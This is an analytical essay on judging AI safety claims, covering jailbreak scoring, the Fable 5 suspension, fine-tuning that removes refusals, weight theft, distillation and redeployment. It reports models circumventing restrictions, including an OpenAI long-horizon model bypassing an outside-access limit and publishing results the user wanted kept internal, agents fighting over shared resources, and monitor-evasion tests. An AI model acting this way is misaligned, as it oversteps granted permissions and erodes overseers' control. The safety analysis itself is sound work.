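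Capability gain in effect measures how much ability the restriction was holding back. A score of 3 means the jailbreak recovered nearly all of it. If a model's weights lacked any dangerous cyber ability, no jailbreak could score above 0, however completely its safeguards failed. The scale is less clear for a weak model, because a jailbreak that removed all its safeguards would fit the descriptions of both 0 and 3. Such a jailbreak should presumably score 0, since the Forum is only interested in jailbreaks that offer more than an attacker can get elsewhere.

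A rating also needs a date, because a jailbreak's score can fall as other tools improve. Anthropic published a similar draft scale in July, with a hypothetical example based on Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell at that time would have scored highly, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner now detects the flaw. A developer therefore shouldn't present a falling score as evidence that its classifiers have improved.

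### Why Anthropic suspended Fable 5

In June 2026, when a dispute about one jailbreak took Fable 5 offline for about 18 days, there was no shared scale for judging how well restrictions held against jailbreaks. Two days after the launch, Amazon told White House officials that its researchers had got past the model's cyber safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also contacted the administration. On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. That evening the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

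The order's stated reason was broader than the jailbreak. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter contained no details and that it understood the jailbreak to be the reason. The administration has also publicly cited the jailbreak. White House adviser David Sacks said officials had asked chief executive Dario Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model and that he had refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). A source close to Anthropic denied this in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's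 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying the company had received no details and had never refused to fix anything.

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. In its first statement, Anthropic mentioned only the vulnerabilities, which it called minor and previously known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, described the exploit and compared Fable 5 with other models. Less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration. On the Forum's later scale, that would be a capability gain of 0. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, but it named the models, so Amazon or the government could repeat the test.

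Critics objected to the decision on several grounds. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the same things ordinary defenders ask. More than 80 security executives and experts asked the administration to lift the controls. They argued in a letter that the jailbreak had unlocked only secure code review and that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to SC Media. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that laboratories might become less open with the government, as Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. Export lawyers doubted that the rules covered a model that customers can use only remotely. CNAS objected that the government had no standing process for judging the severity of a jailbreak.

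In their second argument, the security experts claim more than Anthropic's defence needs and more than Anthropic would claim. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. If the experts' argument were right, Fable 5's safeguards would hold back very little, and the company would have had less reason to build them.

The two sides disagreed mainly about what a safeguard has to achieve. Anthropic assumed some bypasses are inevitable, so a safeguard is adequate if bypasses are narrow or take substantial resources and monitoring catches the rest. It also blocks many harmless requests as a safety margin, and said Amazon's finding fell within that margin. Sacks assumed the safeguards were a barrier between the public and a cyberweapon, and argued that a bypass of such a barrier is serious by definition. In his view, a developer that knows of one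 must fix it or withdraw the product.

Anthropic overstated the effect of this standard when it warned that nearly all new releases across the industry would halt, because officials told Axios that they worried only about models at or above the level of Mythos. The standard would still be very hard for those models to meet, since the AI Security Institute has found a way past every system it has tested. The government's point about uncertainty was better, because a narrow bypass doesn't show how far the next one will reach, and on June 12 officials had only Anthropic's word that this one was harmless. Testing by someone other than Anthropic or its critics could have shown within days whether it was, while users kept access to the product.

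The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks routine coding work more often. According to DW, the company agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that the center's researchers considered both extraordinarily strong.

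### Claims that jailbreak evidence supports

A long test without a successful attack gives only an upper limit on q, the chance that an attempt succeeds. If n independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on q is about 3/n. According to CNAS, testing of Anthropic's final classifier system involved 198,000 attempts, which gives a limit of about 0.000015 per attempt. If q were at that limit, attackers would have a 95% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in another 198,000 attempts. Anthropic says that hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5, so even a large bounty programme may involve far fewer attempts than attackers make after a release.

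| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak produced dangerous answers | The system had the ability, and this restriction failed | The restriction is worthless against every attacker |
| Other available models can do what the jailbreak unlocked | This jailbreak gave attackers little | The next jailbreak will give them little |
| Testers found no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours | Attackers with similar skill and time will probably fail | No universal jailbreak exists |
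| The classifier blocks 99% of a known technique | Anyone copying that technique will usually fail | The classifier blocks 99% of attacks |
| Ordinary users see few refusals | The product remains usable | The safeguards catch most attacks |

Each claim about jailbreak resistance applies to one version of the safeguards. Anthropic's June bounty programme tested Fable 5 with its original classifier, so the 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak are weaker evidence about the product that returned on July 1. The new classifier probably makes the product harder to jailbreak, since Anthropic trained it to block more. A developer who wants to apply the old result to the new version should still repeat part of the test, because retraining a classifier to stop one technique can change how it responds to others.

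## Judging what happens when others can alter or copy the weights

During a jailbreak, the model still runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can log the conversation, ban the account and retrain the classifier that failed. The developer loses part of this control when it lets customers fine-tune the model, and nearly all of it when other people hold the weights, whether the developer published them or somebody stole them.

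| Limit | Customer fine-tunes a hosted model | Developer publishes the weights | Somebody steals the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The customer may weaken it, even by accident | Anyone can remove it | The thief can remove it |
| Filters and monitoring | Still work if the provider applies them to tuned models | Gone, unless users add their own | Gone |
| Account bans | Still work | No accounts to ban | No accounts to ban |
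| Removed ability | Absent until relearned, with data that passes the provider's checks | Absent until somebody pays to relearn it | Absent until the thief pays to relearn it |
| Correcting a mistake | The provider deletes the tuned model | Old copies stay in circulation | Old copies stay in circulation, and the developer may not know of them |

### Customers who fine-tune a hosted model

A company that sells fine-tuning as a service keeps the weights. The customer uploads a file of example questions and answers, and the company trains a private copy of the model on them. The customer uses that copy through the company's API, so the company can still log requests and run its filters. But the customer chooses what the model learns, so trained refusal no longer depends on the developer alone.

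Qi and colleagues showed how little training it takes to undo a model's refusals in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023). They used OpenAI's public service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples for less than $0.20. The model then answered a broad range of harmful requests, including requests for bomb instructions and malware, although the researchers had not trained it on those tasks. Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for AI research, concludes in a policy brief on the work that the training removed the model's guardrails and revealed behaviour that was already there, which means that refusal had suppressed the abilities without removing them.

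The researchers got a similar result with 10 to 100 examples that were not explicitly harmful and that moderation tools did not flag. Ordinary, harmless training data also weakened refusals, but by less. A customer can therefore make a model less safe without meaning to, and a developer can't rule this out by vetting customers for bad intentions.

Providers now check for harmful fine-tuning at several points. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) lists filters on the training data, tests of the tuned model, and moderation while customers use it. Microsoft's Azure cloud platform fails a training job if the data contains harmful content above a set severity. If the job completes, Azure tests the tuned model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it.

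OpenAI also blocks unsafe training files. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a post on the company's developer forum, a customer complained that his file was rejected even though OpenAI's public moderation tool had flagged none of his examples. The company therefore seems to apply a different or stricter check to training files. These checks also produce false alarms. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another customer reported that a tuned model had failed OpenAI's safety tests even though the same data had passed earlier. Somebody replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this.

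Such checks should work fairly well for an honest customer who weakens refusals by accident, since nobody is trying to hide the effect. They are weaker evidence about an attacker. An attacker's training data can look innocuous, and the tuned model can behave well in tests but misbehave under conditions that only the attacker knows. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers attacking GPT-4 through OpenAI's service got past data screening, safety examples added to the training data, testing after training, and output classifiers in one experiment. GPT-4 is an old model, and the result may not carry over to current defences. Still, a provider that relies on several checks has to test them together against someone who knows about all of them.

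Stanford HAI argues that fine-tuning services bring the risk of a closed model closer to that of an open one. This is right about refusals, but a provider that discovers misuse can delete the tuned model and close the account, while a publisher of weights can't do either.

OpenAI is now phasing out customers' ability to fine-tune its models. Since May 7, 2026, it has accepted no fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one, and in July it also excluded organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the remaining customers will be unable to create new jobs from January 6, 2027. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists only three models, all from the older GPT-4.1 family. Tessl, a software company, reports that OpenAI explained the decision to developers by saying that its newest models reduce the need for fine-tuning.

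A safety claim about GPT-6 Astra does not currently have to account for this kind of customer training. A claim about GPT-4.1 does, because tuned versions will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

### Weights that anyone can download

When a developer publishes a model's weights, users decide which safeguards to keep, and many keep none. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 under the search term "abliterated", which refers to models that somebody has altered so that they stop refusing requests. Since the developer can't use a restriction argument, it has to show that the model could not cause serious harm even after a competent attacker had trained it further.

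Before OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make the model by altering its weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, which they called malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges in a coding environment. They then compared the fine-tuned model with other companies' open models and OpenAI's closed ones.

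The tuned gpt-oss model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below the "High" capability level in its safety framework. Compared with existing open models, gpt-oss might marginally increase biological capabilities but did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release the model.

This is an inability argument of the kind Clymer and colleagues describe, and it has two strengths. The evaluators trained the model on the dangerous subjects, and few attackers could match OpenAI's skill at reinforcement learning. They also let the model browse, so the result does not depend on gaps in the model's knowledge.

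The comparison with o3 supports a claim about the absolute level of danger, provided that OpenAI drew the "High" line in the right place and o3 fell below it. The comparison with other open models supports only the claim that this release adds little. Small additions can add up if every developer reasons this way. Ten successive releases, each 5% better than the best open model before it, would together bring an improvement of about 63%, and each developer could truthfully call its own contribution marginal.

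Someone may fine-tune gpt-oss years from now with better methods, better tools and training data written by much stronger models. When a hosted model's capabilities outgrow the margin in its safety case, the developer can write a new case or withdraw the product. A developer that has published the weights can write a new case but cannot withdraw the weights, so its margin needs to cover every improvement that might come while they remain useful to attackers.

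Developers still disagree about whether to publish the weights of powerful models. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The signatories acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that open models help defenders find and fix vulnerabilities, and that defenders need AI as capable as the attackers have. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied days later that open weights seemed at least as likely to hinder the development of safeguards as to help it.

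Recent cases support both sides. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, the safeguards on Claude models misclassified Hugging Face's investigation as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead. But when Anthropic found users working with Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", it banned and reported the accounts. It could do so because Claude runs on systems that Anthropic oversees, and nobody has that oversight when a model runs on the user's own hardware.

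In another case, the security company Mindgard took a week to jailbreak Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model then produced material on chemical weapons, cyberattacks and assassinations. This is good evidence that Kimi's trained refusals are weak, but poor evidence about how much the model would help an attacker, since a fluent recipe may be wrong and CBS News does not report that anyone checked the answers.

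Open models also limit what restrictions on closed models can achieve. Moonshot concedes that its newer model, Kimi K3, trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall, but claims that it does better than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. Where an open model matches a closed one at a dangerous task, filters on the closed model do very little to stop attackers, who can use the open model instead. The closed model's developer could truthfully claim that its product adds little risk, but the reason would be the availability of the open model rather than the filters.

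### Why theft differs from a jailbreak

A jailbreak gets past particular safeguards for particular requests until the developer notices and fixes the problem. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without any of the safeguards around it, so adding another classifier to the product doesn't help. Safeguards that look like independent layers of protection against customers therefore count as one layer against a thief, because they all depend on the security of the weights.

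A developer can't undo the theft of a model's weights. Its later fixes and improvements to the product don't reach the stolen copy. Police might recover a disk, but nobody could be sure that it held the only copy. The developer may also not know about the theft, and so go on presenting evidence about its classifiers when the main risk comes from the stolen copy.

Trained refusal and capability removal both stay with the weights when someone steals them. The experiments with GPT-3.5 suggest that a thief could remove the refusal cheaply. After that, the need to relearn removed abilities is the only part of the developer's safety work that still hinders the thief, and relearning them may also be cheap.

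A thief also needs the hardware and software to run the model. This could stop an individual who steals the weights of a very large model, but not a state or a big company. The obstacle also disappears if the thief sells the weights or posts them online, and posting them amounts to a release that nobody planned or tested for.

### Security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the think tank RAND, sets out a widely used scale for how well developers protect weights from theft. It catalogues 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribing staff, and defines five security levels by the kind of attacker a developer could likely thwart.

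| Level | Attackers it should likely stop | Example of their resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
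| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The measures become more intrusive with each level. The low levels require little beyond the ordinary security practice of a careful company. The higher ones require the developer to keep fewer copies, let fewer people access them, guard against its own staff, and isolate the machines that hold the weights. Nevo and colleagues thought that companies could not yet reach level 5 in 2024, and that doing so would take years and help from national security agencies.

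Developers' published commitments do not reach the highest level of RAND's security scale. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended security at about level 2 for models that reach its first thresholds for cyber and for biological and chemical weapons. It reserved level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. These are the company's own targets and are not evidence that it has met them.

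Anthropic announced stronger security in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 protections* (May 2025), when it released Claude Opus 4. The more than 100 controls included requiring two people to approve access to the weights and limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because weights are large, the speed limit gives the security team time to notice a theft. At one megabyte per second, copying a trillion weights stored in one byte each would take more than 11 days. The speed limit would not stop an employee who could carry the weights out on a disk.

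Anthropic aimed these protections at criminals and other non-state attackers. It left out sophisticated insiders and state programmes that target the company specifically. Since RAND puts insiders at level 3, Anthropic's standard did not fully cover even that level. In its policy at the time, Anthropic justified leaving out states by saying that tests should confirm the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm.

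That reasoning has become harder to defend for Mythos 5, given what Anthropic concedes about expert teams and determined states. Anthropic's restriction argument doesn't cover the attackers most likely to succeed in stealing the weights, so for those attackers the safety case depends on the narrow inability claim about novel weapons.

### Known losses of weights

In two well-documented cases, people outside the company leaked model weights that the developer had given them access to. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later somebody posted a copy on a public forum. Meta tried to have copies removed, but they kept circulating. In January 2024, a version of a model from the French company Mistral appeared on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it.

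Fireworks AI, a supplier that runs models for more than 10,000 business customers, suffered two breaches in October 2026. In the first, hackers used the company's internal credentials to get into customer accounts. Fireworks said the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the company's notice, describes the incomplete models as unfinished model weights. In the second breach, the hackers got in through an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines.

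These were customers' models, and there is no sign that a leading developer's weights were among them. The case matters because an attacker who can't get into the company that trained a model may be able to get into a company that hosts it, or into the host's supplier. We can learn little about the security of copies held elsewhere from a security level that describes only the developer's headquarters.

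Thieves often want access to a model and have no use for the weights. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that investigators at Google have seen criminals hijack companies' accounts with AI providers and resell the use of the models. Fraudulent charges to some victims exceeded $100,000 in a day. The provider can end the theft by cancelling the stolen credentials, and its filters keep working until then. But the thief gets the victim's permissions, so if the developer has lifted some safeguards for a vetted customer, anyone who steals that customer's password gets the less restricted product.

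### Copying ability through the interface

Outsiders can also copy some of a model's ability without its weights by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. Companies routinely distill their own models. The dispute is about outsiders who collect the outputs in violation of the provider's terms.

The US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (September 2026), says the Chinese government was likely aware of this. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They say the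 companies spread their requests over the providers' own APIs, cloud platforms, resellers and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". China rejects the allegations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. Later versions of V3 might explain the entry. The discrepancy doesn't undermine the main accusation, which resembles ones OpenAI and Anthropic had both made earlier in 2026, but it is a reason not to rely on any single item in the advisory's lists.

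How much ability the copies gain is also uncertain. Michael Kratsios, the White House official behind an April memo on the subject, said distillation lets foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A model can match another on the tasks its developers copied and still do worse on others.

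Restricted outputs should limit what a copier gets, because the new model can learn from the original only through its answers. If a classifier blocks questions about pathogens, the copier collects refusals, and if the product sends exploit requests to a weaker model, the copier collects the weaker model's answers. Bruce Lee, Addie Foote and colleagues support this with their finding that a network trained on an unlearned model's outputs does not pick up the knowledge hidden in that model. But their new network learned from nothing else, whereas a company building a commercial model also trains on huge amounts of other text, which may cover the missing subject.

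The restrictions also cover only certain topics, and the copiers mostly want general skills. According to the agencies, Moonshot targeted software engineering and mathematics, and others targeted reasoning and the ability to act as an agent. Providers can't block these without ruining the product. But a model that gets much better at software engineering probably also gets better at finding software flaws, even if the model it learned from refused every question about hacking.

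Other measures target the copying itself. Anthropic bans the accounts involved and has its models summarise their reasoning, since the full reasoning would be better training data. These measures don't stop all copying. Tom's Hardware notes that developers can buy logs of conversations between AI products and their legitimate users, which banning suspicious accounts won't prevent. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the security firm Xint found a flaw that let its researchers move reasoning traces from one OpenAI model to another, which could make distillation cheaper. Fable 5 launched with classifiers against distillation, but the agencies say Moonshot still extracted significant data from it to train Kimi K3.

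The agencies recommend better detection, more intelligence sharing between companies, and subtle changes to the answers suspected copiers receive. The last measure can make safety claims harder to check. An independent evaluator sends many systematic queries from a new account, which may look like distillation, so the provider might quietly give her worse answers. Anthropic's abandoned plan for a hidden safeguard on AI development raised the same problem.

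A distilled model has none of the original's filters, and its developer may publish the weights, as Moonshot does with Kimi. So the original model's developer may be able to claim truthfully that its own product refuses a request, but not that its restrictions keep the underlying skill from spreading. However, distillation is slower and less complete than stealing the weights, and the provider can detect some of it as it happens.

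Another company's model may also make relearning easier, because it can write, on request, the text that someone holding the weights needs to restore a missing ability. The billions of tokens in the agencies' account are roughly a thousand times the 2.09 million that restored medical knowledge in Glarou and Jaggi's most resistant model. The two cases differ in almost every other respect, but the comparison suggests that the amount of text needed would not by itself stop a company of this kind.

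### What a restriction argument must state about the weights

"We protect our model weights with industry-leading security" gives a reader nothing to check. A usable claim would cover the following points:

- Every place that holds a copy, including cloud providers, hosting companies, backups and earlier versions. A helpful-only version deserves particular care, because a thief who took it wouldn't even have to remove the refusals.
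- The strongest attacker that the security should stop, on RAND's scale or a similar one, and whether that includes insiders. The developer should then say what it expects stronger attackers to do with the model.
- The evidence, such as an outside team's attempts to steal a decoy file of the same size from the same machines.
- Who may change the weights through fine-tuning, which checks the tuned models have to pass, and whether the filters stay on.
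- How quickly the developer would detect a theft, whom it would tell, and which of its safety claims it would withdraw.

Theft of the weights is easy to neglect because it doesn't alter the product. Customers would see the same refusals the next day, and the classifiers would score as well as before in tests. But the premise that nobody runs the weights outside the developer's control would be false, so the developer could no longer apply the restriction argument to whoever held the copy.

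The claim also needs an end date, and the date on which the product closes is the wrong one. Developers often keep old weights, and a retired model is as dangerous in a thief's hands as it was on its last day of service. Suppose the chance of theft is 2% a year and the developer retires the product after one year but keeps the weights for five. The chance of theft over the whole period is

1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 9.6%

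and most of that risk comes after the product has closed. The developer can end the exposure early by deleting every copy, if it knows where they all are.

Otherwise the weights need protection until a stolen copy would add little to what attackers can already get. That might take only a year or two for cyberattacks if open models keep improving at their present rate, but it could take far longer for biological weapons if other developers keep the relevant knowledge out of the models they publish. Attackers' skills will change over that time, partly because they will have better AI, so security that is adequate in 2026 may not be in 2030. A developer should therefore date its claim and say when it will retest the claim.

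## Checking a claim when the same model is redeployed

Developers rarely use a set of weights only once. After testing a model, a developer may put the same weights into several products, lift some restrictions for trusted customers, connect the model to new tools and let its own staff work with it. Each of these is a redeployment, and the old safety claim may not apply to it even though the weights are the same.

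A restriction argument covers only the configurations that the developer maintained when it made the argument. If a redeployment adds configurations, the developer has no evidence about them. An inability argument covers every configuration that somebody could realistically put the model in. It still holds after a redeployment if it already covered the new configurations and the testers brought out as much ability as the new tools or users can.

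### How ordinary changes undermine a claim

Widening access from a few partners to the general public can create risks that the old assessment didn't cover. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use, did not discuss the risk that a model with harmful aims of its own might undermine research at other large AI developers or decisions in major governments. Anthropic added both risks to its assessment of Mythos 5 because the public would be using the same weights through Fable 5.

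Anthropic still rated the overall risk as very low, partly because governments adopt new technology cautiously and would probably make only limited use of the model. That could change without Anthropic altering anything, so a developer also has to reassess when customers start using a product differently. In both cases Anthropic counted monitoring as only a weak protection, since it can see much less of what happens at a customer than inside the company.

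The same model can also help some customers more than others. In Anthropic's chemistry tests, Mythos 5 gave more help to users with more expertise. In another exercise, six biologists each worked with a specialist in language models to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three teams with a general microbiologist beat all three teams with a plant-disease specialist. The teams had 16 hours for work that graders estimated would take 40 to 95 working days without AI. Six teams are too few to show that the model can replace specialist knowledge, but the result is a good reason not to rely on a test of novices when the customers are experts or are skilled at using models.

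When a developer lifts a safeguard for vetted users, the evidence about that safeguard no longer applies to them. The safety claim for those users then depends on how carefully the developer chose them, how well they protect their accounts, and whether anyone would notice misuse.

### Internal use and longer runs

A developer's staff may use a model before customers do, and may give it access to the company's code, computers and other AI systems. During Anthropic's internal pilot of Mythos 5, the model sometimes got round restrictions to finish a task, about as often as Mythos Preview had. At least once, agents working in parallel on maths problems used aggressive tactics against each other over shared resources, which a test of a single agent could not have revealed.

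OpenAI described a more serious case in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It had given some staff access to a model built to work alone for very long periods, and the model behaved in ways the company's tests had not captured. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a limit on what they could access, but this one often kept trying. Once, it spent an hour finding a way past a restriction on outside access. It then published results the user had asked it to share only inside the company, because the instructions for the benchmark it was working on called for publication.

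OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions over longer runs, and added a monitor that follows a whole run and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. OpenAI restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks before it published the account.

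This evidence supports the limited, monitored use that OpenAI resumed, but not a wider release. OpenAI gave no figures, and the replays covered only failures it already knew about. It also noted that the model might not attempt the same action in a replay.

Checks on single actions are less reliable over long runs, partly because each step is another chance for a harmful action to get through, as with repeated attempts to get past a filter. If each step independently had a hypothetical 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful and passing the check, a run of 50 steps would have a 0.05% chance of including at least one such step, and a run of 50,000 steps would have a 39% chance. A series of actions can also lead to a harmful result when each action looks acceptable on its own, and a better check on single actions would not solve that problem.

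### How Anthropic widened access to Mythos

Anthropic's rollout of its Mythos models is an example of which evidence a developer renews as it widens access. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview so they could find flaws in their software. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more would join them, and *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that Anthropic was putting Mythos 5 into a security product. Between the two announcements, Anthropic released, suspended and restored Fable 5.

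| Date in 2026 | Change | Evidence that Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| June 2 | About 150 more organisations get Mythos Preview | Security requirements for each organisation, but no new tests of the model |
| June 9 | The public gets Fable 5, on newer weights | Tests of the weights and of the new classifiers, and the two added risks |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns after its suspension | Tests of the retrained classifier, including some by a US government body |
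| August 21 | Enterprise customers can use Mythos 5 through Claude Security | A description of the product's limits, but no new test results |

On June 2 the weights and the purpose stayed the same, so Anthropic had little reason to repeat its ability tests and was right to concentrate on the security of the new partners. But the total risk grows with the number of partners, even if the new ones are as secure as the old ones. If each organisation has a 1% chance per year of losing control of its access, the chance that at least one does is about 40% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. The 1% is invented, but a developer should be able to give its own estimate and say how many partners it would accept.

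The July evidence addressed what had changed, since the retrained classifier was the main new safeguard. Anthropic also opened a programme for outside researchers to report cyber jailbreaks of the restored product.

For the August change, Anthropic argued instead that the greatest danger comes from users who can steer the model directly, and that the danger is much lower if they can receive only a particular output, such as a suggested patch. That is reasonable when the concern is someone who wants the model to write an exploit. But customers still choose the code that the model reads, and an accurate list of flaws in widely used code would help an attacker too. Anthropic said that Claude Security scans code the customer owns and has measures against abuse, but it published no results showing how well either limit holds.

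### What tools and scaffolding add after training

A new tool can increase a system's abilities without any change to its weights. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed such improvements, including tool use, better prompts, scaffolding and picking the best of several answers. They also included fine-tuning, which does change the weights. To compare them, they asked how much more computation the developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. If P(C) is the performance of a model trained with computation C, and an enhancement raises it to P*, the compute-equivalent gain is the number g for which

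P(g × C) = P*

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" surveyed enhancements applied to models after training. Most improved performance by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by as much as a more than twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Somebody with a small fraction of a developer's budget could therefore sometimes get an improvement that would have cost the developer several times its training budget.

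These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and today's models already use many of the techniques they surveyed, so a factor of 5 can't be applied to a 2026 model's ability. The gains also can't be multiplied together, since different enhancements help with different tasks. The main lesson for a safety claim is that the tested version of a system may be much weaker than the strongest version somebody could build on the same weights.

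More recent results show that a model's measured ability can depend heavily on the hardware used in the test. One Anthropic test measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. In June 2026 Anthropic discovered that earlier runs had used whatever type of processor was available, and it repeated the test on a fixed type. Opus 4.7's average speed-up rose from 34.77 to 50.67 times, and Mythos Preview's from 42.42 to 60.81 times, while Opus 4.5's stayed at about 16.5. A developer that added a tool between two such runs could easily have mistaken the processor's effect for the tool's. To measure what a tool adds, testers should run the old and new configurations side by side.

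In the same test, Opus 4.8 reached 32.64 times, well below the older Opus 4.7, because it usually stopped after one round of follow-up improvements. Its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best, so scaffolding that prompted the model to continue might recover much of the difference.

Anthropic also measured how well Mythos 5 could evade monitoring. The model initially did worse than Mythos Preview. After Anthropic optimised the prompts or fine-tuned the model on successful attempts, it came close to the score Mythos Preview had reached without such help. Redeploying a model with better prompts could have a similar effect, even if nobody intends to increase its ability to evade monitoring.

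### Harmless parts that are harmful together

Testing a model and a new tool separately is not enough, because two sets of capabilities can each be safe while their combination is not. Spera (2026) proves this in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, using a set of capabilities and a list of rules. A rule (S, T) means that a system with every capability in S also gains those in T. The closure of a set A, written cl(A), is everything a system can do if it starts with A and applies the rules until nothing new appears. A is safe when cl(A) contains nothing in F, the set of forbidden capabilities.

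To see how this can go wrong, imagine that a company has an assistant that reads customer records and answers questions from staff. A separate program sends newsletters and can't read the records. (This example is illustrative; Spera's own example is booking a trip to Paris.) Let

- A = {read records}
- B = {send email to any address}
- F = {send records to outsiders}

and let the only rule be that a system with both A and B gains F. Then cl(A) = A and cl(B) = B, so both systems are safe. But cl(A ∪ B) includes the forbidden capability. If the company gives the assistant the newsletter program's email tool, the assistant can send records to outsiders, by mistake or because somebody has tricked it. Neither of the original tests could have revealed this.

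The problem arises only because the rule requires two capabilities at once. If every rule required a single capability, anything A and B could reach together would be reachable from one of them alone, so separate tests would be enough.

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new. Logicians have long known of similar results, and security researchers have studied for decades how harmless permissions combine into dangerous ones. The theorem is still useful because it shows that a model and a tool can be unsafe together even if each was safe in its previous product.

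Spera examined 900 recorded runs from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6% included a step requiring several capabilities at once. The tasks were ordinary, so the figure shows that such dependencies are common, but not how often harmful combinations occur. The paper is a preprint, and Spera works for a company and has a provisional patent on the method, so independent replication would be valuable.

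A computer can quickly work out the closure of a proposed configuration, but it will find a harmful combination only if somebody has written down the relevant rule. In this framework, taking a capability away from a safe system always leaves it safe, so a developer that only removes a tool has less to check. Removing a filter can add capabilities, because a filter blocks things that the system could otherwise do.

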